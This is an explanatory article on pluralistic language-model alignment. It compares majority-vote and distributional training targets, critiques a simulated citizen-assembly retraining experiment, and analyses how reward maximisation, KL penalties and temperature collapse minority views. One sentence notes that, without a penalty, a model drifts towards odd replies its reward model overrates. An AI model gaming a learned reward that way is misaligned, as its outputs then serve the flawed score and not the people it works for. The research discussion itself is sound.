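# Majority-position targets and distributional targets in pluralistic language-model alignment

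## What a model can learn from people who disagree

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. These differ from person to person, but Sorensen (2025) observed in the Stanford lecture *Pluralistic Alignment* that most alignment work implicitly assumes a single set. Pluralistic alignment is the research area that drops this assumption. A developer who wants to train a language model on answers from people who disagree has to decide what the model should learn: the most common answer, the proportions in which people gave each answer, the range of reasonable answers, or the ability to answer from whichever point of view a user names.

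Suppose a polling organisation asks 1,000 citizens whether to lower the voting age from 18 to 16, and 550 say no. A majority-position target gives the most popular answer probability 1 and every other answer 0, so the developer would train the model to always answer "no". A distributional target gives each answer a probability equal to the share of the population that holds it, so the developer would train the model to answer "no" 55% of the time. The two targets are nearly the same on a question that splits 95 to 5 but far apart on one that splits 55 to 45, and many of the questions people care about are closer to the second case.

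### Collecting the votes

Researchers often pose such questions as a forced choice between two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a template that describes two states of the world, labels them A and B, asks which one the respondent would prefer, and allows only the letter as a reply. For the voting age, option A might be that the age falls to 16 and option B that it stays at 18. The format makes votes easy to count, but it loses information because nobody can answer "I don't know" or "I barely care". Because the order of the options can sway the answer, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the results.

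A panel is the group of people whose votes the developer counts on one question. The reference population is the group whose answers define the model's target. In an ordinary opinion poll, the panel is a sample from the reference population, and the main worry is whether it is a good sample.

A panel can also consist of simulated citizens, each a language model prompted with a demographic profile (age, occupation, income, state of residence and so on) and instructed to answer as that person would. Mazeika and colleagues drew such profiles from US census records, had each simulated citizen vote, and used the share of votes for an option as the training target. Simulated panels are cheap enough that a developer can put thousands of questions to them. Determining whether they disagree with one another the way real people do requires evidence beyond the vote count.

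### Probabilities and answers

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the book's illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for", with the rest spread over other words.

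When a prompt ends just before the answer to a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to "A" and to "B" as the next token. A researcher can read these probabilities directly, without having the model write anything. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained these first-token probabilities to match a country's survey answers.

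There are two basic ways to pick a token from a model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. If a model assigns 0.55 to "no" and 0.45 to "yes", it will answer "no" every time under greedy decoding and about 55 times in 100 under sampling.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favors its top answer. The software divides the model's scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature below 1 increases the top answer's lead. For the voting-age model, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "no" from 55% to 60%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 88%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability approaches 100%. A developer can therefore train a model to match the distribution of opinion and still end up with one that behaves like a majority-position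 model because of a single setting at deployment.

The repair does not work in reverse, because sampling cannot recover a 45% minority view once training has moved nearly all the probability to "no". Raising the temperature would spread out the model's answers on every question, including uncontested ones. In the lecture, Sorensen gives the example of asking for a random number. After preference training, chat models pick 7 virtually every time, although nothing about the request favours 7.

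### Hard labels and soft labels

Training changes these probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages: pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text; instruction tuning, in which it learns from instructions paired with good responses; and preference alignment, which uses reward to make the model produce the responses that people preferred. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer supplies a target for each example. The training procedure computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the target, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

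The usual loss is cross-entropy. On a question with two answers, let $p$ be the probability that the target gives to "no" and $q$ the probability that the model gives to it. Then

$$L = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

A hard label is a single correct answer. If the developer takes the majority vote as the label, $p = 1$, the second term vanishes, and the loss keeps falling as $q$ rises past 0.55 towards 1. A soft label is a probability for each answer. With $p = 0.55$, the loss is lowest at $q = 0.55$, where it is about 0.69, and rises to about 2.08 at $q = 0.99$. Under the hard label, the loss at $q = 0.99$ is only 0.01.

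How each training step corrects the model's score for "no" depends on the difference $q - p$. Suppose the model starts at 0.70. The hard label pushes it up towards 1 and the soft label pushes it down towards 0.55, even though the two developers used the same 1,000 votes.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared majority labels with soft labels, which record how annotators' answers were distributed. It used three datasets where annotators disagree: pairs of sentences whose logical relation is unclear, messages that may or may not be polite, and ambiguous photographs. Soft labels reduced the gap between predicted and human distributions, measured by KL divergence, by 32% on average with no loss of accuracy. The models were small classifiers on top of fixed representations, so the result applies to chat models only by analogy.

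In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on US opinion surveys. They measured the distance between the model's answers and the public's by how much probability would have to shift, and how far along the answer scale, to make the two match. The distance was 0.163 after training on the most common answer and 0.106 after training on the full distribution. Giving every option equal probability, which requires no training, gives a distance of 0.178, so by this measure the majority-trained model had learned little about what the public thinks.

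Hard labels can preserve disagreement if the developer trains on every vote. For this poll, that would mean 550 examples labeled "no" and 450 labeled "yes". Each label is hard, but the average loss over the thousand examples is the formula above with $p = 0.55$. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) proved in *Same Target, Different Basins* that drawing one vote at random for each example on every pass through the data also gives the same expected loss as a soft label.

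Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared random draws, soft labels and majority labels on a set of images with about 50 human judgments each. On their main error measure, random draws and soft labels performed about equally well (0.505 and 0.510), while majority labels did much worse (0.728). Random draws need to be redrawn during training. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept the same drawn vote for 50 passes, the error rose to 0.669 because the model was learning one person's answer as if it were the truth.

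Language models show much the same pattern. Suh and colleagues also tried copying each survey answer in proportion to its frequency, and with 100 copies per question the distance was 0.107, almost the same as with explicit probabilities. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual people's answers for a single pass, relying on the loss to favour the underlying distribution as long as the model does not overfit. Replacing many answers to a question with a single one removes the dissent, and this matters much more than whether the labels are individual answers or probabilities.

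### Four models, one question

Now put the voting-age question to four models, one for each thing a developer might have wanted.

- The model with the majority-position target answers "no", to everyone, always.
- The model with the distributional target answers "no" in 55% of samples and "yes" in the other 45%.
- The model that covers the reasonable answers gives an account of both sides. Supporters point out that many 16-year-olds work and pay tax; opponents reply that the law treats people of that age as minors in most other respects, and that voting should wait until it stops doing so.
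- The model that follows a stated perspective depends on the request. A user who asks for the view of a youth campaigner gets "yes", with the campaigner's reasons. A user who asks for the view of someone who thinks voting belongs with the legal duties of adulthood gets "no".

A user who asks the second model once gets a flat "no" or a flat "yes" and cannot tell that its probabilities reflect a split. To see the 55%, the user would have to ask many times or read the probabilities. A single reply from the third model shows that people disagree, but it could read exactly the same if the vote had gone 700 to 300.

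*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) names the last three behaviours. Distributional pluralism means the model gives each answer as often as the reference population does. Overton pluralism means the model's response covers all the reasonable answers to a question (in political science, the "Overton window" is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable). Steerable pluralism means the model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user specifies.

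The majority-position target is not on that list, but majority counting can still occur within groups. In the lecture, Sorensen mentions testing a steerable model by checking whether it predicts the most common answer in a given country or demographic group. A model could pass this test by assigning every young person the majority view among young people.

### Whose disagreement counts

So far, we have taken the 1,000 citizens as given. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work available up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) separate two questions that papers in the area tend to conflate. The first is what the model should do with disagreement, and the three kinds of pluralism are the possible answers. The second is whose judgments define success, which they call the human reference. It may be an aggregate population, a country or region that the evaluation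 singles out, or a subgroup such as an age band. Both questions need answers before anyone can test the claim that a model is pluralistic.

Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani collected, only 29 stated both an objective and a human reference backed by real data. Some of the 29 count under more than one type of pluralism, which gives 38 entries: 18 for distributional, 16 for steerable and only 4 for Overton. None of the Overton entries uses a country or a subgroup as its reference. Wu and Bodhwani caution that these counts apply to their own search, not to the field as a whole.

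A model's good match to a national total is weak evidence that it is right about any group within the nation. Suppose that half of 1,000 citizens are under 40, and that 30% of the younger half and 80% of the older half say no, which makes 55% overall. A model that predicted 80% "no" for the younger half and 30% for the older half would also arrive at 55%, but it would be wrong by 50 points about each group. Wu and Bodhwani work through a case like this as a mathematical possibility, not as something they observed.

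The taxonomy covers only the pluralistic objectives. Whose judgments count matters at least as much for a majority-position target, and I'd argue it matters more.

The majority answer among the under-40s is "yes", so a model with that group as its reference would learn the opposite verdict. Both targets also depend on the make-up of the panel. If the older group made up 39% of the panel instead of half, the overall vote would be 49.5% "no". The distributional target would move by five and a half points, while the majority-position target would flip from a certain "no" to a certain "yes".

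Narrower reference groups also have fewer respondents. In a random sample of 1,000 citizens, a result of 55% has a margin of error of about 3 points. If only 50 respondents come from a subgroup, the margin for the same result is about 14 points, and the answer most of them choose may well be one that most of the whole subgroup rejects.

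## The simulated citizen assembly experiment

In February 2025, researchers led by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, retrained a language model on the votes of simulated citizens, six for each question. *Utility Engineering*, which is mostly about measuring what models prefer, covers the experiment in one short section and an appendix. Mazeika and colleagues had asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The larger models chose consistently enough that a single scale, which the researchers call the model's utilities, predicted most of their choices. Some of the results alarmed the researchers, including their estimate that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. On US policy, most models clustered together, in line with earlier reports that models lean left.

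Mazeika and colleagues use the term "utility control" for training that changes such preferences directly. The training needs someone else's preferences as a target, and they chose those of a citizen assembly. In a real assembly, organisers pick members of the public by lottery, and the members discuss a contentious question and look for common ground. They argue that the lottery makes the group representative and that the process leads to a balanced, ethically informed consensus.

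The simulated assembly selects its members by lottery, as real assemblies do, but they don't discuss anything. Although a diagram in the conference version labels one step "Collect Preferences & Reach Consensus", each simulated citizen votes once, alone, without hearing the others' reasons. The experiment is therefore an opinion poll with six respondents, and it lacks any benefit that deliberation brings to real assemblies.

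### Profiles, votes and shares

The profiles came from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Each gave a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. Mazeika and colleagues then randomly assigned each profile a political party, with equal chances of Democrat and Republican. The assignment didn't depend on the rest of the profile, so a rancher in Wyoming was as likely to be a Democrat as a teacher in Massachusetts.

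Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, played every citizen. Its instructions were to take account of the biases and beliefs that fit each citizen's profile and to speak with a matching accent. It was also instructed not to assume "far left ideologies" for Democrats or "moderate ideologies" for Republicans. This is lopsided, since it moves simulated Democrats towards the centre and simulated Republicans away from it. It may have been meant to correct how the model plays partisans without such instructions, but Mazeika and colleagues give no reason for it.

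The experiment drew a separate panel of six citizens for each question. If each citizen's party label was an independent coin toss, about 22% of panels would be expected to have at least five members of the same party. Two questions could therefore get different answers because different people were voting, even if the population felt the same about both.

The questions paired up 373 outcomes. The examples that Mazeika and colleagues list for their experiments range from "You receive a kayak" to a national carbon tax and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. There are 69,378 ways to pair 373 outcomes, and they used 12,746 of them, which comes to 76,476 votes. For a question $q$ with options $o_1$ and $o_2$, the panel's result is the share of its $K = 6$ votes that went to the first option:

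$$\hat{p}(o_1 \succ o_2 \mid q) = \frac{\#\{v_q = o_1\}}{K}$$

Here $v_q$ is a citizen's vote, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". If four of the six choose $o_1$, its share is 0.67.

These votes may partly reflect the order in which the options were listed. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and always chose the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models often express indifference by giving the same letter in both orders. Their main measurements correct for this by pooling both orders, but they don't mention doing so for the assembly. If Llama-3.3-70B also answers this way when indifferent, six indifferent citizens could vote unanimously for "A", and the target would be 1 instead of one half.

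### The two losses

The model they retrained was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the one that played the citizens. The training target was the vote share, which I'll write as $p$, and the loss was the cross-entropy from the voting-age example, averaged over the training questions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-p\log P_\theta(o_1 \mid q) - (1-p)\log P_\theta(o_2 \mid q)\right]$$

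Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $P_\theta(o_1 \mid q)$ is the probability the model gives to the letter for the first option. Any probability the model gives to other words also raises the loss. After a 4–2 vote, the soft label is 0.67 for one letter and 0.33 for the other, so the target is distributional.

One method in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) is direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to raise the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. Here, the preferred text is a consensus statement whose stance matches the majority's. This method therefore applies majority rule during training, whereas Mazeika and colleagues applied it only when scoring the result.

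Training a model on nothing but A-or-B questions could damage its other abilities, so Mazeika and colleagues added a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left\lVert h^{l}_{\theta}(x) - h^{l}_{\theta_0}(x) \right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and $h^l(x)$ is the list of numbers, called hidden states, that layer $l$ computes for a text $x$. The loss is the sum, over all $L$ layers, of the squared differences between the hidden states of the model in training and those of the original model, whose parameters are $\theta_0$. It starts at zero and grows as the model processes ordinary text differently from the original. The texts came from Magpie-Pro-300k, a general collection of instructions and responses.

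Mazeika and colleagues also froze the output layer, which converts the last hidden states into a score for each token. If the hidden states for a text don't change, the model's next-word predictions for that text don't change either. Training minimised the unweighted sum of the two losses in two passes through 10,196 questions. The researchers report that the method preserved the model's performance, but they give no benchmark scores.

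### A soft target with a majority score

Mazeika and colleagues tested both models on the remaining 2,550 questions. They replaced each vote share with the majority's answer and counted how often each model's preference agreed with it. The original model agreed on 73.2% of the questions and the retrained model on 90.6%. With this many questions, chance could account for only a point or two of that difference, so the retrained model clearly got better at predicting which option a panel would favour.

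This score cannot show whether the model learned the proportions. Suppose 55% of the population would say "no" to the lower voting age, and consider four models that give "no" different probabilities.

| Model's probability of "no" | Agrees with the majority | Cross-entropy against 55:45, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | no | 0.695 |
| 0.51 | yes | 0.691 |
| 0.55 | yes | 0.688 |
| 0.99 | yes | 2.078 |

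(A nat is the unit given by natural logarithms.) The majority score rates the model at 0.99 as highly as the one that matches the population exactly, and it fails the model at 0.49, which is only six points off. Cross-entropy gives the first three models similar scores and the overconfident one a much worse score.

In the table, a model's preference is its more probable letter. Mazeika and colleagues use this rule for a related measure but don't state which rule they use for this one. If they had drawn one answer at random per question, the score would have been an even worse test of proportions. It would reward overconfidence, because the model at 0.55 would agree with the majority 55% of the time and the model at 0.99 would agree 99% of the time.

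Cross-entropy needs careful interpretation because its minimum depends on how divided people are. The minimum is 0.69 for a 55:45 split and zero for a unanimous one. Subtracting it gives the KL divergence, which is zero for any model that matches the population. For the 55:45 split, it is 1.39 for the model that assigns 0.99 to the majority position.

Mazeika and colleagues don't report the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the vote shares on the test questions, or any other distance between them. They could have computed the cross-entropy without new data, since it is their training loss applied to the test questions. Training probably moved the model towards the shares, because the loss is lowest there, but how close it came is unknown. They also didn't train a second model on majority labels, a comparison that Suh and colleagues made with real survey answers, so we can't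 tell what the soft labels contributed.

The test questions were also usually new pairings of outcomes that had appeared in training, because Mazeika and colleagues split the questions, rather than the outcomes, into training and test sets. An average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions. A model could therefore do well by learning roughly where each of the 373 outcomes ranks, which is weaker than the generalisation "to new scenarios" that the abstract describes.

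### How much six votes can show

A panel of six can return only seven shares: 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. None of them is 0.55. If the six are independent draws from a population in which 55% would say "no", the standard error of the share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{6}} \approx 0.20.$$

The target for the voting-age question would be 0.5 for about 30% of panels, 0.67 for 28%, 0.33 for 19% and 0.83 for 14%. Mazeika and colleagues write that the vote frequencies allow "fine-grained" targets and capture nuances in the assembly's preferences, but that is hard to defend for a single question.

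Coarse targets may still have been good enough to train on, because their errors go in both directions and average out across many questions, as they do in training on single votes drawn at random. The model could again memorise particular draws, but two passes through the data leave limited room for that. Each outcome also had about 330 training votes across all the questions it appeared in.

They are a bigger problem for the test, where each panel's majority counts as the correct answer. If the population splits 55:45 in favor of "no", a panel of six returns a majority for "no" 44% of the time, a majority for "yes" 26% of the time and a tie otherwise. Even a model that predicted the population's majority perfectly would score only 59% on such questions, with half credit for ties. Given the overall score of 90.6%, at most about a quarter of the test questions can have been that close. The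 score therefore comes mainly from questions on which the simulated citizens leaned clearly one way, where the majority-position target and the distributional target are hardest to tell apart. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how many panels split 6–0, 5–1, 4–2 or 3–3.

They also don't explain how they handled 3–3 ties, which have no majority. They might have dropped the ties, counted them for the first option or tossed a coin. The version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, repeats the procedure and the numbers but doesn't explain this either. If a tenth of the test panels tied and a coin toss settled each one, the highest expected accuracy for any model would be 95%.

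A better test would put 500 of the test questions to 100 simulated citizens each. This would take 50,000 votes, fewer than the experiment had already collected, and would cut the standard error on a 55:45 question to 0.05.

### The claim about political bias

Mazeika and colleagues also report that retraining "visibly reduced" the model's political bias, based on a plot of policy preferences. They measured each model's preferences over 150 proposed US policies, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and had Llama-3.3-70B answer the same questions in the roles of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and other politicians. They then used principal component analysis to reduce each set of preferences to a position on two axes that keep as much of the variation as possible. The main axis accounts for 74% of the variation and separates left from right. Most models are close together on the plot, and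 the retrained one is apart from them.

The caption in the conference version makes a stronger claim, that alignment to the assembly "disperses this cluster". The plot includes only one retrained model, so it shows only that a single model has left the cluster. Mazeika and colleagues give no distance, no margin of error and no definition of an unbiased position.

Half of the citizens were Democrats and half Republicans by design, so training a model on their votes should move it away from a left-leaning group. Where it ends up depends on that even split and on the instructions about how extreme each party may be. The politicians are not independent reference points, because the same Llama model simulated both them and the citizens. If it caricatures American politics, it probably does so in both roles. It's also unclear whether a position near the middle reflects moderate views or near-indifference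 on policies that split the trained model's panels.

The plot tests whether the training shifts a whole pattern of political preferences, which the majority score does not measure. No such test covers the unequal value that models place on lives in different countries. The diagram of the method shows an American life and a Norwegian life becoming equal in value after utility control, but Mazeika and colleagues report no exchange rates for the retrained model.

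### Reception and follow-up

The conference version describes the assembly more cautiously than the original does. It calls the training a "proof-of-concept", and a new limitations section describes the experiments with simulated people as demonstrations, not "production-ready tools". An added impact statement says the assembly has demographic and cultural limitations. These changes don't affect the results, and neither version tests whether simulated citizens vote as real ones would.

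Mazeika and colleagues have released code and data, but no independent group appears to have published a replication of the assembly training. Later work has mostly built on the other half of the paper. For example, the writer Arctotherium used its approach to argue that language models consistently discriminate by political affiliation.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) is more relevant to the assembly. It fits the same kind of utilities, then attaches outcomes to tasks, so that doing a task well would, for example, save 60 giant pandas. Its main finding is a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. The study did not involve an assembly-trained model, but it bears on what retraining a model's answers to A-or-B questions can achieve.

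In one related check, Mazeika and colleagues asked the model open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, and counted how often it named the option with its highest utility. The rate was 36.6% before retraining and 30.0% after. They fairly describe the tendency as "mostly preserved", but even the original model named its top-ranked option only about a third of the time.

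## How a narrow lean becomes a firm verdict

In the simulated assembly, a 4–2 vote became a 67:33 training target. Other methods can turn a 55:45 lean into a near-certain answer in three ways: using a panel's majority answer as the training label, training the model to maximize a reward for giving the more popular answer, or always choosing the most likely token during decoding. Fixing one of these does not fix the other two.

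### Counting

Suppose a developer draws panel members at random from a population in which a share $p$ would say "no" to the lower voting age. For a panel with an odd number of members $n$, the chance that the majority says "no" is

$$W_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ of the $n$ voters say "no", and the sum starts at the smallest possible majority. With $p = 0.55$, the chance of a "no" majority is about 61% for 7 voters, 84% for 101 and 99.9% for 1,001. Panels with an even number of voters can tie, and 30% of six-voter panels do at this split. If a coin toss settles ties, the chance of a "no" label is 59%, exactly the same as with five voters, so the sixth voter doesn't make the label more reliable.

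Now suppose the developer has many questions that split 55:45 and that the model can't tell apart. Each gets a hard label from its own panel's majority. A share $W_n$ of the labels are then "no", so the model minimizes cross-entropy loss by giving "no" a probability of $W_n$. It learns how often "no" would win a panel vote rather than the share of people who would say "no".

When the population is split 55:45, a model trained on the majority votes of seven-person panels gives the majority side 61%, only six points too high. But 39% of its labels favour the minority side, and a model that memorises individual questions will learn those errors as firm answers. With panels of 1,001, fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, and the model gives the 45% minority almost no probability. Even panels of seven exaggerate less even splits considerably, turning 65:35 into 80:20 and 80:20 into 97:3.

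*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes the effect for a simple linear classifier. In the paper's basic model, $m$ labelers judge each example independently, and they agree more often the further the example lies from the boundary between the two answers. Fitting the classifier to every label recovers the labelers' probabilities. Fitting it to majority labels finds the right boundary but inflates the log-odds by a factor that grows with the square root of $m$, so quadrupling the number of labelers roughly doubles the log-odds.

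Majority labels also lose information about how close each vote was. With 1,001 voters, a question that splits 60:40 and one that splits 90:10 both get the majority's label almost every time. Only near-ties still carry that information, and Cheng and colleagues calculate that with $m$ voters per question, the share of near-ties in the data shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. In their experiments, on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, classifiers trained on majority labels were poorly calibrated and made more errors than those trained on all the labels. Majority labels have one advantage in their theory. If the model's assumptions about how labelers disagree are wrong, adding labelers eventually stops improving a model trained on all the labels, but a model trained on majority labels keeps improving slowly.

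Counting can also distort evaluation. Expected calibration error, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, normally treats the majority's answer as the truth. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that a model therefore counts as underconfident if it gives a probability of 0.62 to an answer that 62% of annotators chose. A developer who tuned the model to improve this score would train it to understate the annotators' disagreement.

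Training on every vote or on the vote shares corrects the sharpening that comes from reducing votes to a majority label. Singh and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity in the question, in which case the shares are a better target than any single vote. Enlarging the panel while keeping majority labels makes the sharpening worse, even though each label more reliably identifies the larger side.

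### Reward maximization

A developer can keep every vote and still lose the minority at the next stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers see two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each reply a score $r$, so that the scores reproduce the labelers' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{no} \succ \text{yes}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{no}}}}{e^{r_{\text{no}}} + e^{r_{\text{yes}}}}.$$

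If 55% of labelers prefer "no", the gap between the reward model's two scores is $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20. The reward model therefore preserves the split. The split starts to disappear when the developer trains the language model to earn as much reward as possible.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, begin with an even closer case, in which 51% of labelers prefer one reply and 49% the other. The rewards differ by only 0.04. A model that gives the favoured reply with probability $q$ gets, on average, $0.04q$ more reward than a model that never gives it, so the average reward is highest at $q = 1$. Their Proposition 3.1 shows that when reward is the only term in the objective, the best model always gives a reply with the highest reward. They call this almost trivial, since a weighted average is largest when all the weight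 is on the largest value. A wider gap increases the reward gained but doesn't change which policy is best, so the model answers a 51:49 question with the same certainty as a 99:1 question. Xiao and colleagues call the near disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse".

In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. Without it, the model would drift towards odd replies that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective becomes

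$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has a known exact solution:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

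Dividing the probability of "no" by the probability of "yes" cancels the denominator. Since $e^{r_{\text{no}} - r_{\text{yes}}}$ equals $p/(1-p)$ under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds are

$$\frac{\pi(\text{no})}{\pi(\text{yes})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{no})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{yes})} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, training raises the population's odds to the power $1/\beta$. A 55:45 split has odds of 1.22 to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the tenth power raises these to about 7.4 to 1, or 88:12. At $\beta = 0.05$, the twentieth power raises them to about 55 to 1, or 98:2. The arithmetic is the same as for temperature, which is why a temperature of 0.1 also turned 55% into 88%.

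*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same exponent and reports that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The table gives the probability of the majority's answer when the reference model is even-handed.

| $\beta$ | 51:49 split | 55:45 split | 80:20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 80% |
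| 0.1 | 60% | 88% | 99.9999% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Direct preference optimization needs no reward model, but it has the same optimum and so the same problem.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion with a perfectly flexible model. Stopping early leaves the model less sharp, although Xiao and colleagues note that this only delays progress towards a biased target. The limits of a real model can instead make it sharper. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses tasks where each output is either valid or invalid, and considers a model that can't represent the ideal distribution. As $\beta$ shrinks, a higher share of valid outputs outweighs any loss of variety, so training favours models that concentrate on a few safe outputs. This prediction is qualitative and doesn't include an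 estimate of how far a given model would collapse.

The scale of the rewards also affects the final split, so $\beta$ alone is not enough to predict a model's answers. If the reward model has overfitted its data and exaggerates the gaps between rewards, the split will be sharper than the table suggests. A larger $\beta$ can correct for this.

### What the KL penalty does and doesn't cause

Researchers disagree about how to describe the penalty's role. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to it, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to the expected reward and says the penalty counteracts it. The formula supports the second description. With no penalty, the 55:45 question goes to 100:0. A stronger penalty always moves the result back towards the reference model, but the usual penalty is too weak to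 preserve the split.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best model under a KL penalty gives every answer some probability, provided the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. But at $\beta = 0.01$, the 45% minority's answer has a probability of about two in a billion, so users would almost never see it.

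A stronger penalty introduces a different bias by making the result depend more on the reference model. If the reference model answers "no" 30% of the time, then at $\beta = 1$, where the population's odds pass through unchanged, the trained model answers "no" 34% of the time, which favors the minority's answer. At $\beta = 0.1$ it answers "no" 76% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.05$ 96%. Even a reference model that already matches the population distorts the result, because the formula multiplies in the same preference twice. At $\beta = 1$, a 55:45 split becomes 60:40. No single value of $\beta$ gives the right answer on every question.

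A reference model that strongly favors one answer can outweigh the labelers' preferences. If it outputs "no" once in a thousand times, the trained model will still output "no" less than 1% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, even though most labelers prefer that answer. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with another divergence in the same family doesn't remove the reference model's influence.

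They also found that in practice, for random pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the reference model usually gave nearly all the probability to one reply. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since the probability of a reply is a product over its tokens and falls quickly as the reply gets longer. The finding is weak evidence about opinions, because a model can strongly favour one wording of a view over another while remaining evenly split on the question.

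### Matching the preferences instead

Xiao and colleagues looked for a term $R(\pi)$ to replace the KL penalty, so that the best model would reproduce the reward model's probabilities exactly. This requirement leads to a differential equation,

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0,$$

whose solution is $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$, apart from terms that don't change the optimum. Averaged over replies, it is the entropy of the model's output, which is larger the more evenly the model spreads its probability. For the voting-age question, the objective is now

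$$q\,r_{\text{no}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{yes}} - q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q).$$

The objective's slope is zero where $\log\frac{q}{1-q} = r_{\text{no}} - r_{\text{yes}} = 0.20$, which gives $q = 0.55$. Raising $q$ further would reduce entropy by more than it increased reward. Xiao and colleagues call the entropy term preference-matching regularization.

An entropy bonus works on paper for a question with two answers, but a language model chooses among an astronomical number of possible texts, nearly all of them meaningless. The bonus also rewards spreading probability over those texts, which the reward model was not trained to score. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, and a very high value here goes with unnatural text. The difference was smaller for Llama-2-7B,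 with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48 after ordinary RLHF, but one of its replies just repeated the word "thank".

Xiao and colleagues therefore introduced a conditional version, which applies the entropy term to replies that are likely enough under the reference model and the usual KL penalty to the rest. They evaluated it by generating two replies to each prompt and computing the KL divergence between the trained model's preference between them and the reward model's. The average fell from 2.23 with ordinary RLHF to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

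These are improvements, but a divergence of 1.57 is still large. A model that always gave one of two replies would have that divergence if the reward model favoured the same reply only 21% of the time. The results also come from different settings, with $\beta = 1$ for Llama and $\beta = 0.1$ for OPT. Across the three values of $\beta$ that Xiao and colleagues tried, the best conditional version lowered the divergence by 13% to 41%.

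In the OPT experiments, Xiao and colleagues divided the reward by $\beta$ before matching it, reasoning that the learned reward is imperfect and rescaling may bring it closer to the true one. At $\beta = 0.1$, this turns a 55:45 preference in the reward model into an 88:12 target, so a model would get a perfect score by matching 88:12. Only the runs at $\beta = 1$ test whether the method preserves the split that the reward model learned. None of the runs compares the trained model with fresh human votes.

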